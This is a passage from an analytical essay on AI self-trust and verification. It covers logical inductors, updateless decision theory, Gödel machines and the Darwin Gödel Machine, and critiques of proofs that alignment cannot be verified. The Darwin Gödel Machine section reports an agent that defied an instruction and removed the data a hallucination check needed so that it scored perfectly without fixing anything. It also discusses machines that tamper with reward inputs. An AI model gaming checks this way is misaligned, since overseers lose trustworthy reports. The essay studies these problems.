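- pₙ is a threshold between 0 and 1, and δₙ is a small positive margin. Both are fractions that a program can find in polynomial time. (The threshold may also depend on the prices so far.)
- f(n) is a later day than n, and a program can calculate it in time polynomial in f(n).
- wₙ is a weight that depends on the price of φₙ on day f(n). It is 0 if that price is at most pₙ and 1 if the price is at least pₙ + δₙ, and it rises in a straight line in between.

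Write Eₙ for the value that the agent expects on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem states that for every logical inductor,

Eₙ(φₙ × wₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ).

The sign ≳ means that any shortfall of the left side below the right shrinks to zero as n grows. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the agent's expected value for wₙ is 0.5, roughly an even chance that it will later be more than 90 percent sure of φₙ. Then the left side must be at least about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. So the agent now expects φₙ to be true in at least about 90 percent of the cases where it will be that sure.

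This is close to what A1 lacked when it wanted to leave the registers to A0. Suppose the agent gets a new pair of registers each day, with a harder puzzle and one suggested answer, and its later self will enter the answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. With the earlier stakes of $20 and $1,000, an entry at 99 percent is worth $9.80 on average. If the agent trusts its later self's confidence, it can leave the decision to that later self without knowing what it will do.

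At 98 percent, however, an entry loses 40 cents on average. A shortfall of one percentage point therefore makes the handover a mistake, and the theorem doesn't specify a day by which the shortfall will be smaller than that. A logical inductor would still count as one if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, so the theorem gives no assurance about any decision on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also only forms beliefs, and would need a separate method for making decisions.

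The theorem still holds if the sentences φₙ are about goodness, whether the prover works from Keeper's theory or Breaker's. If a theory leaves some moral question open and an agent assigns 95 percent probability to the wrong answer, it expects that probability to be about 95 percent, on average, after further thought.

### An agent with no wish to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues started from decisions instead of beliefs. In their sense, an agent trusts another if it has no preference for modifying the other agent within a stated range of changes. An agent can also trust its later self in this way. An AI that trusted people in this way would not interfere when they tried to change it.

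An ordinary expected-utility maximiser can fail to trust itself. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, paying on heads is a policy worth $45 on average, so the agent would rewire itself to pay if it could. Without that rewiring, it refuses once the coin has landed heads, because paying would then only lose it $10.

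Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by having the agent take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, meaning an action for every possible observation. The other, UDT 1.0, considers one observation at a time and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to the agent's original probabilities.

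The first theorem, about UDT 1.1, assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. For any policy that involves rewiring, another produces the same behaviour without it, if necessary by pretending to rewire. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to rely on a later decision, whereas the Vingean principle requires trust without that kind of prediction.

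The second theorem is about UDT 1.0, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it presses red in the other round, red is worth $4 and green only $2, so it presses red. It would do better to press green and rewire itself to press green again. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each action under that policy at least as highly as the action it would choose itself. The agent then never strictly prefers to rewire itself. But the authors say that its trust then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that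 it believes its own decisions are good".

### The third theorem, with two observations

The third theorem has the UDT 1.0 agent reason about its own decision rule. To see how it works, imagine a delivery robot that chooses a road on Monday and a load on Tuesday. Its utility is the number of parcels it delivers:

| | Light load on Tuesday | Heavy load on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Coast road on Monday | 6 | 10 |
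| Hill road on Monday | 3 | 4 |

On Monday the robot can also take the coast road and rewire itself to choose the heavy load on Tuesday. The theorem makes five assumptions:

| Assumption | In plain words | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each rewiring fixes the response to one other observation and can't force further rewiring | It fixes Tuesday's load and nothing else |
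| Fine-Grained Fairness | Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then making the same later choice anyway | The coast road with rewiring is worth 10, like the coast road and a heavy load without it |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent values "the later action from the best combination", described only in those words, at least as highly as the best combination itself | It expects at least 10 parcels from the coast road and "the load in the best pair", even if it hasn't worked out which load that is |
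| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best when judged alone belongs to the best combination | It is certain that Tuesday's rule will pick the load in the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its rule, but may not know which action the rule will pick | It is certain that it will take the load its rule picks |

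The proof then goes through in five steps:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the coast road with rewiring is worth 10.
2. No pair of ordinary choices is worth more than 10.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the coast road followed by "the load in the best pair" is worth at least 10.
4. By Action Coordination, that is the load that Tuesday's rule will pick.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot already expects to take that load. So the coast road without rewiring is worth at least 10 too.

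Rewiring therefore has no advantage. The second theorem assumes that the agent approves of its decisions, but here the robot reaches that conclusion by reasoning about its rule, and it needn't know which load it will choose.

The robot does need to know how good the choice will be. Suppose it hasn't worked out Tuesday's choice and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rule will pick the light load. It then expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 parcels from the coast road, so rewiring is better by 0.4 parcels. Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this case by requiring the robot to value an unknown choice as highly as it would if it already knew the answer.

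Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. So the assumption already contains much of the self-trust that the theorem was supposed to explain. An agent can also satisfy the assumption by overestimating its later choices, and then its trust comes from overconfidence.

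The paper also describes its limits on rewiring as severe, and they rule out a complete replacement like A1's successor. It notes too that the agent must have expectations about its own expectations. This requires something like Christiano's framework, and that framework is not computationally feasible.

They would like to use logical induction instead, but it fits badly with UDT. A UDT agent does what its initial beliefs recommend, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything. The agent should therefore use what it has learned since, unless it has a reason not to.

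A variant of the coin example shows the difference. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should treat the coin as fair and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but they offer conjectures rather than a theorem and don't yet know what would count as an observation when an agent only thinks for longer.

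### Allowing for a small error

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a write-up that was online by June 2026, tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax. Because it is unsigned and undated, its longer proofs need checking before anyone relies on them, but its first theorem is easy to confirm. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, it prefers rewiring by at most ε, because the other steps of the proof add no error. In the robot's case, both amounts are 0.4.

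The write-up then argues that ε can average out to zero if an agent faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the results. This argument requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices at different observations are related, or an agent that forever keeps trying every combination of ordinary actions, including the disastrous combinations, though more and more rarely.

Even if the proofs are right, an average error of zero is a weak guarantee for this purpose. Suppose the robot undervalues its later choice by 0.4 parcels on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and is right on the others. Its average error tends to zero, yet it prefers to rewire itself on infinitely many rounds. If the rewiring is permanent, doing it once affects every later round.

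### What the agent trusts itself to do

In all three theorems about UDT, the agent judges its later choices by its current utility function. It trusts itself if it expects those choices to serve this function at least as well as any available rewiring would, whatever the function is.

The proof is the same if the robot has Breaker's values and the numbers in its table count broken promises. Suppose somebody offers to rewire Breaker on Monday so that on Tuesday it will choose the action that breaks six promises instead of the one that breaks ten. Breaker declines because it prefers to break more promises.

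## Self-rewriting programs that replaced proofs with tests

The delivery robot in the previous section considered rewiring only one later choice. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite all of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The design remains theoretical. Since 2025, several working systems have used the name but replaced the proof with a test.

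### The Gödel machine

One part of a Gödel machine interacts with the environment, using any method the designer chooses, while another searches for proofs. The designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment (with probabilities where necessary) and the utility function. A typical utility function is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

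The search produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove a "target theorem", which states that running a rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. Once the machine has such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace the whole program, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that setting out now is better than carrying on. It can then rewrite itself to make that one decision and leave the rest for later.

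Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that if the Gödel machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it makes is globally optimal, meaning that the rewrite has higher expected utility than waiting for the search to find a different one. If the machine leaves its program alone, the search continues and may find a better rewrite later. The value of leaving the program alone therefore includes the value of every later rewrite, so a proof that switching now is better takes them all into account.

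This guarantee depends on the initial axioms, and their consistency is not quite enough. Suppose one axiom falsely states that pulling a lever produces a reward. The axioms may still be consistent, and the machine may prove that it should pull the lever for as long as it runs. Rewriting is better than waiting only if the target theorem is true, so the axioms must be sound, at least for comparisons between the two.

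The guarantee is also relative to the given utility function. The machine can replace that function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one. This stops it from switching to a function that gives huge rewards for nothing, but it means Breaker's machine would have the same guarantee as Keeper's. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which transfers the theorem to a related design, treats the axioms and the utility function as read-only data supplied from outside.

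Finding the proofs could take an extremely long time. Schmidhuber's initial search runs proof-writing programs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. With ten possible instructions, a program of 100 instructions gets a share of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so the upper bound he proves on the search time is about 10¹⁰⁰ times what that program needs by itself.

### Where self-reference gets in the way

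Fallenstein and Soares compared the Gödel machine with an agent of their own design. An untrusted component of this agent suggests an action, with a proof that the action is at least as good as a fallback. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise uses the fallback. If the fallback consists of remaining this kind of agent, the result is essentially a Gödel machine. They found that it has trouble approving successors and comparing a rewrite to doing nothing.

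The Löbian obstacle arises when a Gödel machine's successor would use the same theory as the machine itself. It seems to affect even Schmidhuber's modest example of a machine that doubles the speed of part of its proof searcher. He thought it might be easy to prove that this rewrite is worthwhile. But finding later rewrites sooner is an advantage only if those rewrites are good, and the machine can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

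The machine can't prove that acting now is better than waiting, because it can't prove its own theory consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the search could find a "proof" in favour of any rewrite, and it might happen to choose the best one possible. The machine therefore can't rule out that waiting would lead to the best possible result.

A Gödel machine can sometimes avoid both problems. Suppose a lever gives one unit of reward per pull, the machine can pull it once per time step, and nothing else gives more. Every step without a pull loses a unit that the machine can never recover, whatever its search finds later. The machine can therefore prove that switching to a program that only pulls the lever is better than waiting, without assuming anything about its future proofs. Schmidhuber noted that in such an environment the machine may delete its proof searcher. The argument works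 because the new program needs no more proofs, so the argument doesn't help the machine approve a successor that will keep improving itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber didn't see it as a major drawback that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove useful, because humans can't do much in those cases either. But people often adopt a change because they tried it and it worked. Some of his earlier programs did something similar, undoing changes to themselves that had not led to faster rewards.

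In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues returned to testing because they thought most changes to an AI system could not, in practice, be proved beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

Their system improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a large pretrained model, which never changes, and ordinary code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The system starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

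1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

A low score doesn't exclude a working agent from the archive, but it makes the agent less likely to become a parent. An agent that solves a fraction s of its tasks and has c working children is chosen with a probability proportional to

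1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c).

Among agents without children, one that solves 50 percent of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20 percent. Having four working children reduces an agent's chances to a fifth of what they would be with none.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to Python projects, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The system's successful changes included letting agents replace part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and having a model choose the best of several attempts. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

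Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping weaker agents helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

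"Darwin Gödel Machine" argues that the improvements are general, but the evidence is mixed. When run with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent's code scored 59.5 percent and the original code scored 19.0 percent. On Polyglot, the improved code had almost no advantage after the model was changed. It scored 33.3 percent against the original code's 32.0 percent with one model, and 36.8 percent against 35.6 percent with another.

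### A perfect score without a repair

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault. When its input was very long, the underlying model sometimes made up the output of a tool it had never run, such as a report that a program had passed its tests. An automatic check searched the agents' records for invented output, and each agent received a score between 0 and 2. The agents could not see the checking code.

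One agent scored 1.67 by partly correcting the fault. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, without correcting anything. Despite an instruction not to, it had removed information that the check needed to detect the fault.

This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a search that tries many changes and selects for high scores will favour a change that disables the check as much as one that repairs the fault. Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the checking code from the agents made this kind of cheating less common but did not prevent it.

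The main experiments had a similar weakness, because the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests for the failed task and could have suggested building the answers into the agent. The authors inspected the records and changes by hand and found no sign of this.

### How later systems check their changes

An agent that scores well at coding may not be good at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber and others introduced in October 2025, therefore rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the value by testing descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares agents that attempted the same tasks,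 and agents from different lines of descent, to find which changes are worth passing on.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. The researchers chose the best agents by their scores on training or validation tasks, then tested them on new tasks. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, the median score on new papers rose from 0 to 0.71 over five runs, although part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format. The evaluation procedure stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

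Testing on new tasks guards against agents that have merely adapted to the old ones, but if a system tries enough changes, some will score well by luck. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better validation score does not justify a change unless the range of programs the agent can reach stays limited relative to the available data. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that AIDE², another recent system, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

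Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, offer a compromise between proof and ordinary testing. Their method compares each candidate version with the current one on freshly sampled tasks, and accepts it only if a statistical test shows an improvement. Any such test may pass a useless change by chance, so the method limits the total risk to, say, 5 percent. It can allow the kth test a risk of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5 percent for the first test and 0.83 percent for the second. These risks never add up to more than 5 percent, so the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5 percent, however long the system runs.

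One of their simulations shows why such a limit is needed. A simple rule accepted any candidate that did better on eight sampled comparisons. Over 40 rounds, 76.5 percent of runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement.

Later tests are stricter, so they need more data. By one of the formulas in the paper, about 9,500 comparisons are enough to give a real improvement of five percentage points a 90 percent chance of passing the first test, and about 14,700 are enough for the tenth. A more efficient test might need fewer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluated even its best SWE-bench agents on only 200 tasks.

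The guarantee applies to one fixed measure of performance. It also assumes that candidates can't alter the evaluator, its data or the record of how much risk the system has already used. A system that could rewrite its own evaluator would need a separate argument to justify doing so.

### Proof and testing as grounds for a change

Testing doesn't conflict with Gödel's or Löb's theorem, because a test score is not a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs each new agent and counts the tasks it solves, without having to establish that everything the agent concludes is true. It can therefore accept a successor at least as capable as itself, whereas a proof-based agent would refuse.

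Limits on computation still apply. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no program that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Letting the program make random choices, with a bounded chance of error, doesn't help. The problem is solvable if each evaluation has a fixed limit and the number of proposals is finite and known, since a program can then check them all. But an "improvement" then means only a higher score on the limited evaluation.

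A proof from true axioms can cover situations that nobody has tested, but it doesn't ensure that the machine is maximising the right quantity. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the machine's total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-digit input reads "11". Suppose the machine could prove that a rewrite would make it tamper with the device that sends this input, so that it received "11" more often. The proof would be correct and the target theorem true, so the machine would make the rewrite.

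The same problem can arise with a test even without tampering. *Hyperagents* points out that its paper-review task measured agreement with the conferences' decisions, not the quality of the reviews. An agent with a perfect score would have accepted every bad paper the conferences accepted.

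## Published proofs that AI alignment cannot be verified

Several papers claim to prove that no program could read the code of an arbitrary AI and decide whether that AI would ever do harm. Such a program would cover the cases that testing leaves out. Most of the papers rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. A program's behaviour here means which output, if any, it gives for each input. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

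For example, call a program safe if it never outputs the command PRESS, which releases a poison. Suppose that a verifier V could read any program's code and always decide correctly whether the program is safe. Choose any program x and any input w, and write a new program N that does the following, whatever its own input is:

1. Run x on w.
2. If that run ends, output PRESS.

If x halts on w, N outputs PRESS, so it is unsafe. If x runs forever, N never reaches step 2, so it is safe. By deciding whether N is safe, V would therefore also decide whether x halts on w. Since x and w could be anything, V would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so V cannot exist.

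With a small change, the same proof works for other properties. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, consider the opposite property instead.) Pick a program q that has the property, and change step 2 to "run q on N's own input". Then N has the property exactly when x halts on w.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. Their proof uses a program like N, with an instruction to harm humans in place of PRESS. They concluded that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

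### Every program and one program

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a reply. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone who reads its code can see that it never outputs PRESS. (The sentence it prints is true, but that isn't our reason for thinking the program safe, since a dangerous program could print it too.)

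Rice's theorem implies that every verifier fails on some program, but no single program makes every verifier fail. For any given program, either a verifier that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is right, even if we don't know which.

In practice we want a proof of safety, but a consistent theory to which Gödel's second theorem applies can't prove every safe program safe. Let T be such a theory, and let Searcher be a program that looks for a proof of 0 = 1 in T and outputs PRESS if it finds one. Searcher is safe because T is consistent, so it never outputs PRESS. T can't prove that Searcher is safe, because it would then prove its own consistency. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states the general point accurately, at least for rulebooks that never certify an unsafe program.

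But a designer rarely needs Searcher. A program that does nothing forever behaves the same way as Searcher, and T can easily prove it safe. A designer can also give any program a final step that replaces the output PRESS with "do nothing". T can prove the new program safe without examining the rest of its code, and if the original program was safe, the new one behaves the same way. So for this property, every safe behaviour can be produced by a program that is easy to verify.

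### What a superintelligence would have to be like

Alfonseca and colleagues extend a result about arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program, that its input may contain any program, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. If the machine carries out whatever program it receives, including any harmful operations, no algorithm can always predict whether it will do harm. But a machine that can run any program doesn't have to run every program it receives. As CSER pointed out, designers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, and we don't conclude from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

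Alfonseca and colleagues thought formal verification would be useless because it works only for restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express every program. But such a language can also express simple programs, some of which can be verified. For example, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues verified a proof-checking kernel written in CakeML, which is Turing-complete.

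They also used "busy beavers" to illustrate the difficulty. A busy beaver is a Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer, that writes the most symbols before halting of any machine with the same number of internal states. When they wrote, the five-state case was still unsettled, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did.

An online collaboration determined the fifth Busy Beaver value in July 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) presents a computer-checked proof that establishes whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts when started on a blank tape. Those that halt do so within 47,176,870 steps. In *Turing machines deciders, part I*, Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025) describe some of the programs the project developed. Each recognises one type of endless behaviour and may return "unknown" when a machine doesn't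 fit. No finite collection of such programs will work for every number of states, but this problem involved only five-state machines. Engineers can also design an AI to be easy to analyse, which nobody had done with these machines.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes this use of Rice's theorem. He develops a separate formalism for the traits of machines and concludes that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is contained or moral is not necessarily impossible. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* nonetheless uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But a laptop is about as expressive as a real machine can be, and we can predict what it will do if it runs only a program that prints one fixed sentence.

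### Fixed systems and finite hardware

The most ambitious version of the argument is in Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 paper, which concludes that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. For a fixed system with unlimited inputs, this conclusion is Rice's theorem.

The paper supports this with a discussion of Gödel that contains the mistake noted in the first section, that first-order logic is too weak to contain PA. The mistake doesn't affect the main results, which come from Rice's theorem and don't depend on any choice of formal theory. The paper is also right that a framework containing PA must leave some true safety claims unproved, as Searcher shows.

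Gumbau Mezquita argues that because real computers are finite, we could check every state of one hardware configuration, but we could not certify safety across all configurations. He infers this limit from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list exactly those sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The theorem is again about a method that must work for every sentence. Many particular sentences are true in every finite structure and have short proofs, and a safety claim might be one of them. A designer may also need the claim to hold only on the hardware the system will use.

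Checking even one configuration can take too long. Gumbau Mezquita points out that some of these checks are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. If, as most computer scientists believe, such problems have no fast general solution, then no verifier can be sound, fast in every case and complete, meaning that it certifies every safe system. This is right, but a verifier can be sound and fast if it gives up completeness, as a proof checker does when it rejects any system submitted without a short enough proof.

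*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) relies on similar results, citing a proof by Agarwal that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. It correctly describes these as worst-case results, but uses them to argue that alignment is not solvable. A worst-case result shows that some systems are hard to check, and a designer can try to build a system that is easier to check.

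### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's main new theorem is about self-modification. A rewriting rule turns each program into a successor. Let P be the alignment property, and suppose that:

- Programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour.
- The program that never outputs anything lacks P, and so does its successor.
- At least one program that has P has a successor that lacks it.

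The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor either both have P or both lack it. The proof is correct. Matching one's successor in this way is a property of a program's behaviour, and Rice's theorem applies because some programs have the property and others don't. The silent program has it, while a program that has P but whose successor lacks P does not.

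The paper draws two conclusions that don't follow. One is that no algorithm can tell whether a program *known* to have P will keep it after the next rewrite. The theorem covers all programs, including those not known to have P, and the question may be undecidable only because of those. That is the case in the paper's own example, where P is "gives an output for every input". The rewriting rule keeps the program's output for input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input. Every program that has P therefore loses it, and an algorithm that always answers "it will lose P" is right about all of them.

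The other conclusion, that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, has a counterexample. Let the answer 0 be the command PRESS, and let P be "answers every input, and never with 0". The rewriting rule adds 2 to every odd answer and changes every even answer to 0. It turns a program that always answers 2 into one that always answers 0, so it satisfies all three assumptions. But it turns a program that always answers 1 into one that always answers 3, then 5, then 7, and so on. This program's behaviour changes at every rewrite, yet a one-line proof by induction shows that it never loses P.

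The theorem does rule out a checker that predicts the effect of any such rule on any program. Amin's modifiable interpreters, described earlier, don't need such a checker because they accept a change only when it comes with a proof.

### Who checks the checker

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on can never succeed. He assumes that every supervisor is Turing-complete and rewrites itself under a rule like the ones above. His theorem on self-modification then implies that no algorithm can certify in advance that a supervisor will keep doing its job, so every finite chain ends in a supervisor that nobody has certified. He applies this argument to proposals for supervising advanced AI such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a judge.

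The argument repeats the earlier mistake of applying a theorem about all programs to each particular supervisor. It also requires supervisors to rewrite themselves, but a supervisor could be a fixed program. Gumbau Mezquita rejects simple supervisors on the grounds that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a finite part of a system's behaviour, so the system can misbehave elsewhere.

That is true of testing. He proves that if the inputs to be tested at each stage are fixed in advance, and the verifier passes any system that gets them right, then some sequence of systems passes every test while misbehaving on all other inputs. This is a good reason not to rely on a predictable list of tests. (Since these systems misbehave on every untested input, one surprise test would expose them.)

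A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without running any of them. For example, we know that a program whose only instruction is "answer 1" will never answer 0, because we can read the instruction. A small program that never changes can check a proof, even if the AI that found it is enormously complex. Gumbau Mezquita grants that such a checker could be fast, but objects that an AI that has to prove its actions safe would be unable to take some safe actions. This may make the AI much less useful, but it isn't a failure of verification.

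A chain of supervisors could therefore end in a checker of a few hundred lines, like the kernel of HOL Light. Somebody still has to trust that checker, and the bugs in Lean show that even a small one can be wrong. But those bugs were programming errors, which Rice's theorem doesn't make inevitable.

### Outputs too complex to certify

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) instead uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

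Let x be a record of one interaction with an AI, consisting of the input, the output and a policy that the output should satisfy. Hasan proves that for any sound theory T with computable axioms, there is a limit beyond which T proves no statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n". The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose T proves such a statement for n = 1,000,000.
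2. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in T until it finds one of a statement of this form with this n, and then outputs the x it mentions.
3. The program has to contain the axioms of T, the search procedure and the number n. Suppose this takes 10,000 bits.
4. The complexity of x is then at most 10,000.
5. But T is sound, so the complexity of x is greater than 1,000,000, which is a contradiction.

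For larger values of n, the program grows only by the few extra bits needed to write n, so the contradiction remains.

This theorem is correct, but the policy plays no part in the proof. Without the policy, it is a theorem about complexity that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant outputs above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because T may still prove that x is compliant even though it can't prove that x is both compliant and highly complex.

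Suppose the policy is that a car must stop at least two metres from any obstacle, and the record contains a camera image and the car's distance from the obstacle when it stopped. Random noise in the image can make the record as complex as we like, but T can still prove compliance by comparing two numbers. More generally, if a program can check whether a record complies with the policy, any T with enough arithmetic can prove compliance for each record that complies. Hasan's examples, collision avoidance and minimum stopping distance, seem to be policies of this kind.

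He recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This advice is reasonable but hard to reconcile with his conclusion, because if T couldn't certify some compliant outputs, those outputs would have no proof in T to attach.

### Tasks that a growing system cannot solve

Majumdar's paper of March 2026 is about what AI systems can do, not whether they are aligned. He considers a series of ever larger systems, each able to solve every task the previous one could. His first theorem is that the gain in the share of tasks solved from each system to the next must shrink towards zero. This is true of any rising quantity that can't exceed 100 percent. The theorem is compatible with a series that solves 50 percent of tasks, then 75, then 87.5, and so on, approaching 100 percent.

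His second theorem uses Rosser's version of the incompleteness theorem to argue that each system leaves some task unsolved. Majumdar notes that a system solves every arithmetical question its formal theory settles. He then infers that the system doesn't solve the questions its theory leaves unsettled. This doesn't follow, just as someone who doesn't live in London may still live in England. The proof works if we assume that the system can answer arithmetical questions only through its theory. Even then, the unsolved questions might be a negligible share of all tasks, and the next system in the series might solve them.

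Majumdar also correctly cites Löb's theorem as a limit on a system's ability to verify its own reasoning, but his proof that unsolved tasks persist doesn't use the theorem.

### Systems built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can verify the alignment of every AI. They conclude that designers should build AIs that are aligned by construction, using parts and operations already proved to be aligned. They also propose that every AI should be guaranteed to halt.

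They assume a judge function, a program that reads an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is aligned. A feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of steps, so it always halts. If its inputs are always L bits long, we could run it on all 2^L of them and apply the judge function to each output. For 80 bits, that would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ runs. It would take less computation to apply the judge function each time the network is used, and replace any output it rejects with a standard one it accepts.

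Agents are harder to verify because they run a model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a step counter, or a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any reward. They claim that once a system is certain to halt, its alignment becomes decidable.

Even for programs that always halt, no general verifier can determine whether a program ever outputs PRESS. For any program x, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs x for n steps, and outputs PRESS if x has halted by then and "do nothing" otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it outputs PRESS for some n if and only if x halts. A verifier that worked for every program that always halts would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The neural network avoids this problem because it has only finitely many possible inputs.

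Replacing bad outputs, on the other hand, doesn't always require the model to halt. If safety only means never giving an output that the judge function rejects, a model that runs forever is safe because it gives no output. Halting matters when the system also has to give an answer.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee for one finite system doesn't extend to whatever the system becomes after rewriting itself. This is a fair objection to checking all 2^L inputs once, but it has less force against a filter on the outputs. The filter's guarantee holds for any model, including one that repeatedly rewrites itself, provided the model can't change the filter or bypass it.

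### What the proofs count as alignment

The papers differ in who does the judging and in what the judge has to establish:

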